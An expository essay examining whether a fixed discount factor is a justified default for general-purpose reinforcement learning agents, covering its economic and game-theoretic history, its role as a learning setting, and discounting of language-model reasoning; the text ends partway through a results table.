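# Fixed Discounting as a Default for General-Purpose Reinforcement Learning Agents

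## What does a discount factor do, and what is being questioned?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that represents how well the step went. The aim is to find a way of acting that earns a lot of reward over time, but this aim is incomplete until someone decides how a reward now compares with a reward later. The usual way to compare them is with a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward one step away counts for 99% of the same reward now, and a reward two steps away for about 98%. Fixed discounting means using one γ for all states, actions and times.

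In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silviu Pitis granted that fixed discounting had worked for tasks with well-defined objectives, such as games, but objected that nobody had established that it suits general-purpose use, such as modeling human preferences. Whether this objection is serious depends largely on what the discount factor γ is for, and researchers have used it for several purposes.

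### Policies, values and tasks that never end

The standard model, the Markov decision process (MDP), consists of states, actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, rewards, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything that matters for the future. If what happens to a delivery robot depends on its battery level, the state has to include that level.

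A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state ("recharge below 20%, otherwise deliver"). The value of a policy π, starting from state s, is the discounted sum of rewards that it brings in on average:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

The E stands for expectation, since both the world and the policy may involve chance. Every term after the first contains at least one γ. Taking it out leaves the value of the next state, s′, inside the bracket:

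V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γV^π(s′)]

This is the Bellman equation, which turns an infinite sum into a relation between the values of neighbouring states. Most algorithms in the field work by making their estimates satisfy it. For the best possible policy, the equation takes the maximum over actions: V*(s) = maxₐ {R(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)]}, where R(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s.

Value in this sense follows from the rewards and the γ that a designer specified. Utility represents how good a prospect is according to the preferences the agent is meant to serve. Most of the dispute over fixed discounting is about when the two match.

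Episodic tasks, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze, come to an end. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that a finite task doesn't need discounting, because a finite number of bounded rewards has a finite sum at γ = 1. Designers often discount anyway to encourage the agent to finish quickly. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that at γ = 0.99 a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. At γ = 1 both routes are worth 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the shorter one.

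Continuing tasks, such as running a building's heating, have no last step. A policy that earns 1 per step forever and a policy that earns 2 per step forever both have an infinite total, so plain totals cannot rank them. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the sums are finite and the second policy comes out at twice the first. (Reward per step, without any discount, would rank them too.)

### Reading the number

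The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). That sum is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead the agent takes into account. At γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps.

Rewards beyond the horizon still count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has weight 0.37, and about 37% of the total weight lies beyond that point. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps that contain all but a fraction ε of the total weight. For a fixed discount this is log ε / log γ, rounded up, which gives 459 steps for ε = 1% and γ = 0.99. A reward 1,000 steps away, however, has a weight of about 0.00004, so a loss of 20,000 units at that distance weighs less than a gain of 1 unit now.

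Hyperbolic discounting weights a reward at delay t by 1/(1+kt) instead of γ to the power t. Setting k = 0.01 makes the first step almost identical to γ = 0.99, which shows how the two shapes part ways:

| Delay in steps | Fixed, γ = 0.99 | Fixed, γ = 0.999 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.905 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.368 | 0.091 |

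Under the fixed discount of 0.99, each extra step of delay always reduces a reward's weight by 1%. The hyperbolic curve also reduces it by about 1% per step at the start, but by only about 0.09% once the reward is 1,000 steps away.

Small changes in γ matter a great deal when γ is near 1. Pitis notes that a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 100 at γ = 0.990 and 111 at γ = 0.991, an increase of over 10%. Such a change can alter decisions because raising γ increases the value of later rewards by a larger proportion than that of earlier ones. Given a choice between 105 units now and 1 unit per step forever, an agent with γ = 0.990 takes the 105 units, while an agent with γ = 0.991 takes the stream.

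*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses small two-branch examples to show that γ alone can determine which branch an agent chooses. In the simplest case, the left branch gives a reward of 1 immediately and the right gives 2 one step later, so left is better when γ is below 0.5 and right is better when it is above. The paper also has an example where the agent goes left for very small and very large γ and right in between. For instance, suppose left gives 1 immediately and 6 two steps later, while right gives 5 after one step. Left is then worth 1 + 6γ² and right 5γ, so right is better only for γ between 1/3 and 1/2. It therefore isn't safe to assume that raising γ makes an agent steadily more patient and moves its behaviour in one direction.

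### The same γ with a different clock

The discount factor applies per step, not per second, and the designer chooses how long a step lasts. A step might be a tenth of a second for a robot's motors or a day for a shop's stock orders. In Murphy's example, γ = 0.95 with steps of 0.1 seconds gives a horizon of 2 seconds. With steps of one day, the same γ gives a horizon of 20 days.

Changing the length of a time step can reverse an agent's choice, even if the rewards and everyone's opinion about waiting stay the same. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can have 1 unit of reward now or 2 units in a minute. If a step lasts one second, the minute is 60 steps and the later reward has weight 0.55, so waiting is worth 1.09 and the agent waits. If an engineer speeds up the control loop so that a step lasts a tenth of a second, the minute becomes 600 steps, the weight falls to 0.0024, and the agent takes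 the 1 unit now.

The solution is to set the discount rate per unit of time and calculate γ from it. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) gives the formula γ = exp(−λΔt), where λ is the discount rate and Δt is the length of a step. It takes the formula from earlier work by Akametalu and colleagues. In the example above, if the step is cut to a tenth of a second, γ must rise from 0.99 to about 0.999.

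Pitis compares the effect to interest rates, where an annual rate is larger than a monthly one for the same loan. On that reading, the effect only reflects the length chosen for a step and is not in itself an objection to fixed discounting. It is harder to handle when steps differ in length within one task. If an assistant sends a message in one step and waits a week for a delivery in the next, no single Δt fits both steps. To discount at a constant rate λ per day, its designer needs a per-step discount γ that varies with the action, but the standard MDP holds γ constant.

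### Three things a discount can stand for

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, distinguish discounts that are part of the problem from discounts that are part of the method used to solve it. In the first case, γ can represent either a preference about when rewards arrive or a risk that the process stops.

The most literal reading of the discount factor γ is as a preference for sooner rewards. A unit of reward t steps away is worth γ to the power t. In money terms, γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ, or about 1.01% per step at γ = 0.99. Some apparent impatience has other sources, such as inflation or doubt that the reward will arrive. Pure time preference is what remains after removing the effects of risk and growing wealth, and it means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later.

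In the second reading, γ is the chance that the process continues after each step, so the agent need not be impatient. At each step the process has a chance 1−γ of ending for good, whatever the agent does. Someone may switch the robot off, or its engine may fail. The chance that the process is still running after t steps is γ to the power t. An agent that wants the largest expected total reward before the end should therefore give a reward at delay t exactly that weight, and its expected total equals the discounted sum. At γ = 0.99 the process lasts 100 steps on average, and this average is the effective horizon. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) accordingly classifies discounted problems as finite-horizon and describes the common label "infinite horizon" as a mistake.

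This justification holds only if the risk is the same everywhere and the designer knows it. Dewanto and Gallagher caution that a constant γ may be inaccurate where the chance of ending depends on the state or the action, as it surely does for a robot near a staircase. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) considers a termination rate that is constant but unknown. Averaging the survival curve over a gamma distribution of possible rates gives weights of 1/(1+t/β)^α, where α and β describe the agent's beliefs about the rate. For α = 1, this is the hyperbolic formula with k = 1/β. Intuitively, a process that has survived for a long time probably has a low termination rate, so the next step looks less dangerous than the first did.

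In the third use, γ is a setting of the learning algorithm, not a description of what anyone wants or what might break. Dewanto and Gallagher call this artificial discounting. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) holds that γ should ideally come from the task, but observes that with neural networks a lower γ generally makes performance more stable, even when the objective has no discounting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) treats 0.99 as the default and reports a trade-off around that value, with larger factors making long-range planning easier but learning less stable. A γ of this kind should be judged by whether the resulting policy scores well on the real objective.

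One γ can serve more than one of these purposes at once. If people's impatience justifies a factor of 0.999 per step and the machine survives each step with probability 0.995, the correct factor is their product, about 0.994. Nobody can recover the two parts from the product, yet each depends on different evidence. If engineers made the machine more reliable, the survival part should rise while the impatience part stays the same.

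### The argument against the default

Spelled out, the challenge that Pitis raised becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers adopted fixed discounting for convenience.
2. A general-purpose agent needs an objective that fits the preferences it serves.
3. Some reasonable preferences do not fit a fixed discount.
4. So fixed discounting is not justified as a default for general-purpose agents.

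Pitis supports the first premise by noting that the field's stated reasons for discounting were practical, and the third with a set of axioms for rational preference that allow the discount to vary with state and action.

A general-purpose agent is one whose designer does not know its tasks in advance and so cannot tune a reward and a γ for each. A chess program is not general-purpose in this sense, however well it plays. A general-purpose agent has to weigh very different goods against one another, some of them far in the future, for people who never wrote down their preferences as rewards.

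A "default" is what a designer uses unless there is a special reason to use something else. The argument concerns the form of the objective, not a preset number such as 0.99, which is what "default" often means in software. If the third premise is true of a set of preferences, changing γ from 0.99 to 0.999 will not help, because no single γ fits those preferences.

"Justified" is the most ambiguous of the three terms. It could mean that fixed discounting follows from conditions that any sensible set of preferences must meet. That would be the strongest defence, but the third premise directly contradicts it. More modestly, it could mean that fixed discounting leads to good enough decisions across the tasks such an agent will face, with fewer drawbacks than the alternatives. Engineers justify most of their defaults in this second way, and it seems unreasonable to demand more of fixed discounting.

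A defender of fixed discounting can challenge each step of the argument. The first premise shows only that the question is open, because a convenient choice may also be correct. The second is ambiguous, since "fits" might require the objective to rank all policies correctly or only to rank the best one first. The defender can try to answer the third by moving the awkward preferences into the rewards or the description of the states, leaving γ unchanged.

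The conclusion also doesn't follow directly from the third premise, because a default can be justified despite some exceptions. To show that fixed discounting is unjustified in the modest sense, a critic has to show that the exceptions are common or serious for the agents in question, and that some workable alternative handles them better. A critic can show that it is unjustified in the strong sense with just one reasonable set of preferences that no fixed discount can represent.

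## Why was a fixed discount adopted, and why does it suit games?

The first premise of the argument against the default is that researchers adopted fixed discounting for convenience. Pitis gives thin evidence for this, mainly two short quotations that don't mention the discount. One, from Sutton and Barto's textbook, is about making "precise theoretical statements", and the other, from Abbeel and Ng, is about rewards as a compact way to define a task. The reasons for including γ and keeping it constant go back to economics in the 1930s and to the mathematics of games and industrial planning in the 1950s.

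### Samuelson's simplifying assumption

*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces the economic study of patience to John Rae. In 1834, Rae explained how much people save by their wish to leave something to their heirs, their capacity for self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the pull of immediate pleasure. Paul Samuelson combined these influences into one constant discount rate in his 1937 article *A Note on Measurement of Utility*.

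Fievet (2021) argues in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that Samuelson's main aim, as his title suggests, was to measure how much satisfaction extra income brings, which ordinary market choices don't reveal. Samuelson imagined giving someone a sum of money to spend over a period, with the unspent part earning interest at a rate r. If this person discounts future satisfaction at a constant rate π and maximises the discounted total, the satisfaction from the last unit spent at time t must be proportional to e^((π−r)t). An economist who knows both rates can then infer the person's utility from their spending. Suppose π is 5% a year, r is 3%, and the person spends 100 a week now and 80 a week in ten years. An extra unit of spending must then be worth e^0.2, or about 1.22, times as much to them at 80 a week as at 100.

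The constant rate makes this measurement possible. If π changed in some unknown way, nobody could tell whether the person spent less later because their patience had changed or because of the shape of their utility. Samuelson assumed a constant rate "for simplicity" and called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise such a sum. He also rejected the formula as a guide to what people should do, writing that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed" (quoted by Frederick and colleagues).

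The article does suggest a better defence, though only near the end and as a minor point. Samuelson observed that someone who plans again partway through, discounting from the new present, will keep to the original plan. Robert Strotz later examined this property, called time consistency, in its own right. According to Frederick and colleagues, the model became standard largely because it was simple and looked like compound interest, and evidence that people behave this way played little part. Tjalling Koopmans derived the formula from axioms in 1960, which added to its standing after economists had already adopted it.

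### Shapley's chance of stopping

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, arrived at much the same sum without referring to patience. In a stochastic game, two players choose their actions at the same time, and their choices determine a payment from one to the other and the probability of moving to each possible next state. In Shapley's version, there is also always some chance that the game ends.

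Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, shows what this chance does for the mathematics. If no payment is larger than M and the chance of stopping is never smaller than s, the expected total can be at most

M + (1−s)M + (1−s)²M + … = M/s.

If each payment is at most 1 and the chance of stopping at each step is at least 1%, the expected total payment is at most 100. This is also the value of a reward of 1 per step forever at γ = 0.99.

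Shapley's stopping chance, however, can vary with the state and the action. Gimbert and Zielonka (2004) explain in *Discounting infinite games but how and why?* that a game that stops with probability α(s) in state s has the same expected total as an endless game in which each passage through s multiplies the later payments by 1−α(s). This discount, Γ, depends on the state and reduces to a fixed γ only when the stopping chance is the same everywhere. They report that later papers and textbooks kept a single factor because having more than one seemed useless and only added "clutter".

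This history supports the premise much better than the two quotations do. Discounting entered game theory as the probability that play continues, and it was made constant only later, to simplify the formulation. Pitis's proposal to let the discount vary is therefore partly a return to the 1953 formulation, but it also allows Γ to exceed 1, which a probability cannot do.

Gimbert and Zielonka also describe games that need more than one discount factor. In a parity game, which computer scientists use to check that a system behaves correctly, each step produces a whole number, and the result depends on whether the largest number that recurs forever is odd or even. A 6 that recurs forever, however rarely, must override any number of 5s. An average over time can't do this because it gives more weight to whatever happens more often. Gimbert and Zielonka credit de Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar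 with observing that discounting such games properly takes several different factors. A fixed discount therefore doesn't suit every game, though it does suit those where points add up or where the only result comes at the end.

### Machines, taxis and policies for γ near 1

The Markov decision process (MDP) came from industrial planning. Bellman (1955), in *Notes in the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, studied when a firm should replace its equipment, and Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, analysed the long-run behaviour of a recurrence that arose from such a problem. The state might be a machine's age and condition, and the actions might be to keep or replace it. Discounting has an obvious meaning for a firm, which can earn interest on money it hasn't yet spent. At 5% interest γ is 0.952 per year, so putting off a purchase of 10,000 by a year saves 476. Pitis cites Bellman's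 problem as a sign that the MDP began as a model of particular tasks, and that seems right, since a replacement schedule didn't need a formula that would also fit a person's whole life.

Howard's *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960) introduced policy iteration, which repeatedly calculates the value of a policy and improves the policy. The book applies the method to taxi operation, baseball and car replacement before covering discounting in a separate chapter, so one of the field's basic algorithms did not depend on a discount. David Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) proved that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1, now called a Blackwell-optimal policy.

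Blackwell's result shows that the exact value of γ stops mattering above some threshold, but that threshold depends on the problem. In the earlier choice between 105 units now and 1 unit per step forever, the stream is worth more for every γ above about 0.9905. If the immediate offer is 10,500 units, γ has to exceed about 0.9999. A designer who doesn't know the agent's tasks in advance can't be sure that any particular γ is high enough.

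### What the convenience consists of

In *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018), Sutton and Barto introduce discounting when they turn to tasks that never end, to keep the total reward finite. A discount also guarantees that the standard algorithms converge on the right answer.

Take value iteration, which starts from any guess at the value of each state and applies the Bellman update to all states, over and over. One pass through the states is a sweep. The guarantee takes three steps to prove:

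1. Suppose that the current estimates are wrong by at most e in any state.
2. For each action, the update adds the expected reward to γ times the average estimate for the next state. The reward contributes no error. The average is off by at most e, so γ times the average is off by at most γe.
3. The update then takes the best action's figure. If the figure for every action is within γe of the truth, so is the highest one.

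Each sweep therefore multiplies the largest possible error by γ. Mathematicians call an update with this property a contraction. At γ = 0.99, the error halves in about 69 sweeps and falls to 1% of its starting size in 459. At γ = 0.999, it takes about 693 sweeps to halve, so a higher γ requires more computation. The contraction property also implies that only one set of values satisfies the Bellman equation. If there were two, an update would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged, which is impossible.

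Convergence is no longer guaranteed at γ = 1. For example, if a single state gives a reward of 1 per step forever, value estimates that start at 0 grow to 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit. At γ = 0.99, they go to 1, 1.99, 2.97 and eventually approach 100.

None of this requires γ to be constant. Kalogiannis proves the same result for Shapley's games with 1−s in place of γ, where s is the smallest stopping chance in the game, so the stopping chance can vary. Similarly, a discount that depends on the state and the action gives a contraction whenever its largest value is below 1. Mathematical convenience therefore explains why researchers discount, but not why they use the same discount everywhere, except that one number is easier to write down, program and tune.

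Discounting is also not the only way to get finite totals. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, call the discount factor arbitrary and say it has little meaning in engineering. Planning methods for robots usually end the task at the goal. In their version, the robot can take a special action at the goal that adds no cost and keeps it there, so the total cost is finite whenever the robot can reach the goal. For games that go on forever, *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* drops Shapley's requirement that play must end and still provides an algorithm that converges.

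Georgiev and colleagues also work out conditions under which discounting stops an agent from ever reaching its goal. For example, suppose a robot receives a penalty of 1 for each step it stands still, or 3 per step for the 50 steps it takes to reach a goal, where the penalties end. The total penalty is 150 for going to the goal and infinite for standing still forever. At γ = 0.99, however, the discounted totals are about 118 for going and 100 for standing still, so the robot never sets off.

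### Why games are a favourable case

The rules of a game such as Go determine who has won, so a programmer can define the objective without finding out what anyone prefers. Because play also ends, the total reward is finite without a discount.

Most importantly, programmers can use a game's final score to check whether discounting has made the agent play worse. Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1. One style of play wins 55% of games in 20 moves each, while another wins 60% but takes 100 moves. Without discounting, the first style is worth 0.10 per game and the second 0.20. At γ = 0.99, the first is worth 0.082 and the second 0.073, so the agent picks the style that wins less often. A programmer who has an agent of each style can find the mistake by counting wins, and can then raise γ.

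The designers of the best-known game-playing systems chose quite different discounts:

| System | Game | γ in training | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | Backgammon | 1 | Points won against opponents |
| DQN | Atari video games | 0.99 | Game score |
| AlphaGo | Go | 1 | Games won |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | 0.998, later 0.9997 | Games won |
| MuZero | Go, chess and shogi | 1 | Rating based on games won |
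| MuZero | Atari video games | 0.997 | Game score |

The board-game programs did not discount rewards. The learning rule in Gerald Tesauro's *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) contains no γ. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo to predict the final result of a game from positions within it, and a win counted in full no matter how many moves away it was. These programs used a fixed discount only in the trivial sense that γ was always 1, so their success is not evidence for a γ below 1.

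Video games award points throughout play, and designers did use a discount when training agents for them. In *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Mnih and colleagues trained their deep Q-network (DQN) with γ = 0.99. The agent made about 15 decisions per second of play, so its effective horizon was less than 7 seconds. A point scored a minute after a decision had a weight of about 0.0001 in training, but it counted in full toward the game score they used to evaluate the agent. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020), Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with no discount for the board games and with γ = 0.997 for Atari.

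The gap between the rewards used in training and the measure of success was widest for OpenAI Five, a team of agents that played the battle game Dota 2. OpenAI measured success by whether the team won. *OpenAI Five* (2018) describes raising γ during training from 0.998 to 0.9997, which increased the time a reward takes to lose half its weight from 46 seconds to about five minutes. Since a match lasts around 45 minutes, victory had only about 0.2% of its full weight at the start of a match even at the higher setting, and the agents relied on smaller rewards during the match, such as those for kills.

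In these cases, a fixed γ below 1 was useful because it led to policies with high undiscounted scores, which the designers used to evaluate agents. That is evidence in favour of the method, but it doesn't suggest that the discounted sum was what the designers wanted.

### Does a convenient origin matter?

A defender of fixed discounting can accept nearly all of this history, since a convenient choice may still be the right one. Convenience also matters because an agent has to compute its plans, and one that pursues a slightly wrong objective well may serve people better than one that pursues the right objective badly. In some problems, the discount also represented something real, such as interest or the chance that a machine would break down.

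Interest and the risk of breakdown justify a constant discount factor only where the interest rate or the risk is itself constant, so they are a weak defence of using one γ for every task. Each also implies a particular value of γ, which a designer can estimate from interest rates or failure records, so neither justifies choosing 0.99 because it trains well.

The first premise therefore holds in a narrower form than Pitis gave it. People often had a substantive reason to discount, but they mostly used one constant factor for simplicity. Koopmans's axioms or the demand for consistency over time might still justify the constant factor, but given this history, its long and successful use does not. That record would be strong evidence if people had spent those decades checking discounted sums against human preferences. Samuelson declined to claim that the two matched, and the builders of game-playing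 systems had a score to check against instead.

A general-purpose agent often has no such score. For example, a household assistant that plans in daily steps with γ = 0.99 could keep putting off a roof repair, because a leak ten years away has almost no weight. Its estimates of its own performance would still look good, because it calculates them with the same γ. Only someone with a separate idea of what the household wants could notice the error before the roof leaks.

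## Is the discount part of the goal, or a setting that helps learning?

A defender of fixed discounting can answer the leaking roof example by treating γ purely as a setting of the algorithm, like the learning rate, which controls how far each new observation moves an estimate. A learning rate isn't meant to represent human values, so if γ is the same kind of setting, it matters much less that some reasonable preferences don't fit a fixed discount.

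*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) made this defence precise by using two discount factors. The evaluation discount is part of the problem and measures how good a policy is. The planning discount is used by the algorithm that searches for a policy, and the designer may set it to whatever works best. In the roof example, the household might evaluate plans at 0.9999 per day, which gives a leak in ten years about 69% of its full weight. The assistant could still plan at 0.99, as long as its plans scored well at 0.9999. They probably wouldn't in this example, but in other problems planning with a lower discount gives better results than planning with the evaluation discount.

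### How planning less far ahead can produce better plans

Planning over a shorter horizon saves computation. Jiang and colleagues showed that it can also produce a better plan when the agent has to learn how the world works from limited experience. Such an agent counts how often each action led to each next state, treats those frequencies as the true probabilities, and calculates the best policy for this estimated model. If the plan depends on rewards many steps away, it relies on many of these estimates in a row, and their errors build up.

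The problem resembles overfitting, where a statistical model fits noise in its data. To show the connection, Jiang and colleagues fixed the states, actions and rewards and counted the policies that would be optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one (barring ties), which takes the largest immediate reward in every state. The count never falls as γ rises, and for γ near 1 it is at least A^(S−2), where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more candidate policies, the one that looks best is more likely to do so because of noise in the data.

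They also proved a limit on how much value the agent can lose by planning with an estimated model and a planning discount γ, when the evaluation discount is γₑ:

loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n)

R is the largest possible reward, n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and the limit holds with probability at least 1−δ. The first term is the loss from being shortsighted, and it vanishes when γ = γₑ. The second is the loss from errors in the model. If γₑ is 0.99, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the first term from 90R to zero, but it multiplies the factor in front of the square root by 100. Compensating for that would take at least 10,000 times as much data. The limit is too loose for choosing γ, since no policy can lose more than 100R in this case, but it explains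 why the best planning discount tends to lie somewhere in the middle and to rise with the amount of data.

Jiang and colleagues supported this with experiments on 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. They set the evaluation discount to 0.99 and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short runs of experience. The best planning discount averaged only about 0.4 to 0.65, and it rose as the data grew. They found a similar pattern in a planner that had an accurate model but could sample only some of the possible futures. An intermediate planning depth worked best, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

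Temporal-difference learning, a common learning method, repeatedly moves its estimate of a state's value towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the next state. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) proved in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that running it with a reduced γ gives the same sequence of estimates as running it with γₑ and adding a penalty of (γₑ − γ)/2γ times the square of each estimated value, once the rewards and the learning rate are rescaled to match. For γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the penalty is 0.05 times the squared value. This kind of penalty, which statisticians call a regulariser, pulls estimates towards zero so that a few unusual observations can't push them too far.

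In their tests on small grids, the reduced discount helped most when the agent had little data, when the data covered the states evenly, and when the agent was slow to move between parts of the grid. Uniform coverage matters because the penalty on each state is proportional to how often the agent has visited it. A rarely visited state therefore gets little correction, although its estimate is among the least reliable.

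This is good evidence that a designer may have reason to plan with a γ below the one that defines the goal, but weaker evidence for making fixed discounting the default. Amit and colleagues got similar gains on the small grids by leaving γ at 0.99 and adding a standard penalty on the size of the estimates, so the benefit doesn't require changing the discount. With larger function approximators, the two methods sometimes differed. Also, no single planning discount was best throughout. When Jiang and colleagues compared 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99, the two lower values did badly with plenty of data, and 0.99 did badly with little.

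Later work moved further from a single discount setting. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, studied agents with accurate models and identified features of the rewards and transitions that limit the harm from a short horizon. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) varied the horizon by state, according to how much error the agent's model accumulates around each one, which made learning considerably more efficient than with the methods it was compared against. If γ is a tool for coping with an inaccurate model, it makes sense to lower it in states where the model is less accurate.

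### A goal that the agent never reaches

A discount used as a tool can also make the result worse, as with the robot that stood still to avoid the penalty for its trip. We can calculate how high γ must be to prevent this in an example from Georgiev and colleagues. It has six states in a row, numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts at 0 and the goal is at 5. It can move one state up or down, and a move down from 0 leaves it at 0. Each step from state x carries a penalty of x + 1, and the penalties stop once the agent reaches the goal. The full trip has a total penalty of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while staying at 0 carries a penalty of 1 per step forever.

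With a discount, staying costs 1/(1−γ) and going costs 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴:

| γ | Cost of staying at 0 | Cost of reaching the goal | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 3.56 | Stay |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | 11.43 | Stay |
| 0.95 | 20.00 | 13.11 | Go |
| 0.99 | 100.00 | 14.60 | Go |
| 1 | Infinite | 15.00 | Go |

Setting the two costs equal and simplifying gives 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ = 5γ⁴, which holds at γ ≈ 0.916. Below that value the agent never leaves state 0, no matter how long it runs or how well it has learned the costs. At γ = 0.9, an agent that starts at state 2 still goes on to the goal, but one that starts at state 1 returns to state 0 and stays there.

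The natural reply is to pick a higher γ, which Georgiev and colleagues consider but distrust. This seems adequate in a row this short, because 0.99 works and an engineer who sees that a robot isn't moving will soon find the cause. But with the same rule for costs and the goal at state 50, the threshold rises to about 0.9992, and an agent with γ = 0.999 stays at state 0 forever.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

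Blackwell's theorem guarantees that some policy, called Blackwell-optimal, stays optimal for every γ close enough to 1. But several policies may be optimal at a given γ, and an algorithm could return one that stops being optimal at a slightly higher γ. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) solves this problem by defining the Blackwell discount factor, a critical value below 1 above which every policy that is optimal for the discounted problem is also Blackwell-optimal. A designer who knew this value could choose any γ between it and 1 and use an ordinary algorithm to find a Blackwell-optimal policy.

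The critical value exists in every MDP with finitely many states and actions. The argument goes as follows:

1. The value of a fixed policy, as a function of γ, is one polynomial divided by another.
2. The difference in value between two policies therefore has the same form. It is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many values of γ.
3. Two policies can change places only where their difference is zero. There are finitely many pairs of policies and finitely many starting states, so there is a last value of γ at which any pair changes places.
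4. Above that value the ranking never changes again.

The critical value is 0.916 in the row of six states, as calculated above, and about 0.9992 in the longer row. Grand-Clément and Petrik also derive an upper limit on the critical value without assuming anything about how the states connect. But a designer has to know the rewards and transition probabilities to calculate this limit, and those are usually what a learning agent is trying to find out.

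Setting γ very close to 1 as a precaution takes more computation and more data. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) describes another problem for tasks where some reward arrives at nearly every step, as profit does in a business. Suppose one policy earns 2, 0, 2, 0, ... and another earns 0, 2, 0, 2, .... Both average 1 per step, but the first is slightly better because its rewards come sooner. At γ = 0.999 the two are worth 1,000.5 and 999.5. An error of a tenth of a percent in the agent's estimates can hide the difference, and the shared part of the two values grows as γ approaches 1. Most games don't have this problem because they give no reward until the end. Schneckenreither's solution is to learn the average reward separately. On his test problems, which included deciding when to admit customers to a queue, this method found the best policy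 where standard discounting did not.

### Discounting a language model's reasoning

Discounting recently worked well as a tool for training language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to reason through a problem before they answer. Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) tried to shorten it with a discount in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*.

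They treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. A program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. With no discount, the expected reward is simply the model's accuracy. With a discount, a correct answer is worth less the longer the model took to reach it. If p is the probability of a correct answer, and L the average length of the successful attempts, then for γ near 1 the value is approximately

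p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

As γ approaches 1, the part that involves length shrinks towards zero, so length matters only for choosing between equally accurate policies. Ayoub and colleagues prove that in any finite set of policies, those that remain optimal for all γ close enough to 1 have the highest accuracy in the set and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful reasoning.

How close γ has to be to 1 depends on the policies being compared. Suppose one policy is right 80% of the time and always uses 500 tokens, while another is right 78% of the time and uses 300. At γ = 0.9999 the first scores higher, about 0.761 against 0.757. At γ = 0.9998 the second scores higher, about 0.735 against 0.724, so lowering γ by 0.0001 makes the higher-scoring policy two percentage points less accurate.

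Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with and without a discount. They discounted only the reward for correctness, and only by the number of reasoning tokens. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on a test of school mathematics fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers. They added a separate penalty to keep each update small, since a model trained to be brief can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. They chose the lowest γ that did not reduce accuracy in training.

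On two mathematics tests, the two smaller models gave responses 13% to 22% shorter, and accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points in either direction. Ayoub and colleagues tried the two larger models on four harder tests:

| Model | Test | Accuracy, no discount | Accuracy, discount | Tokens, no discount | Tokens, discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
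| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
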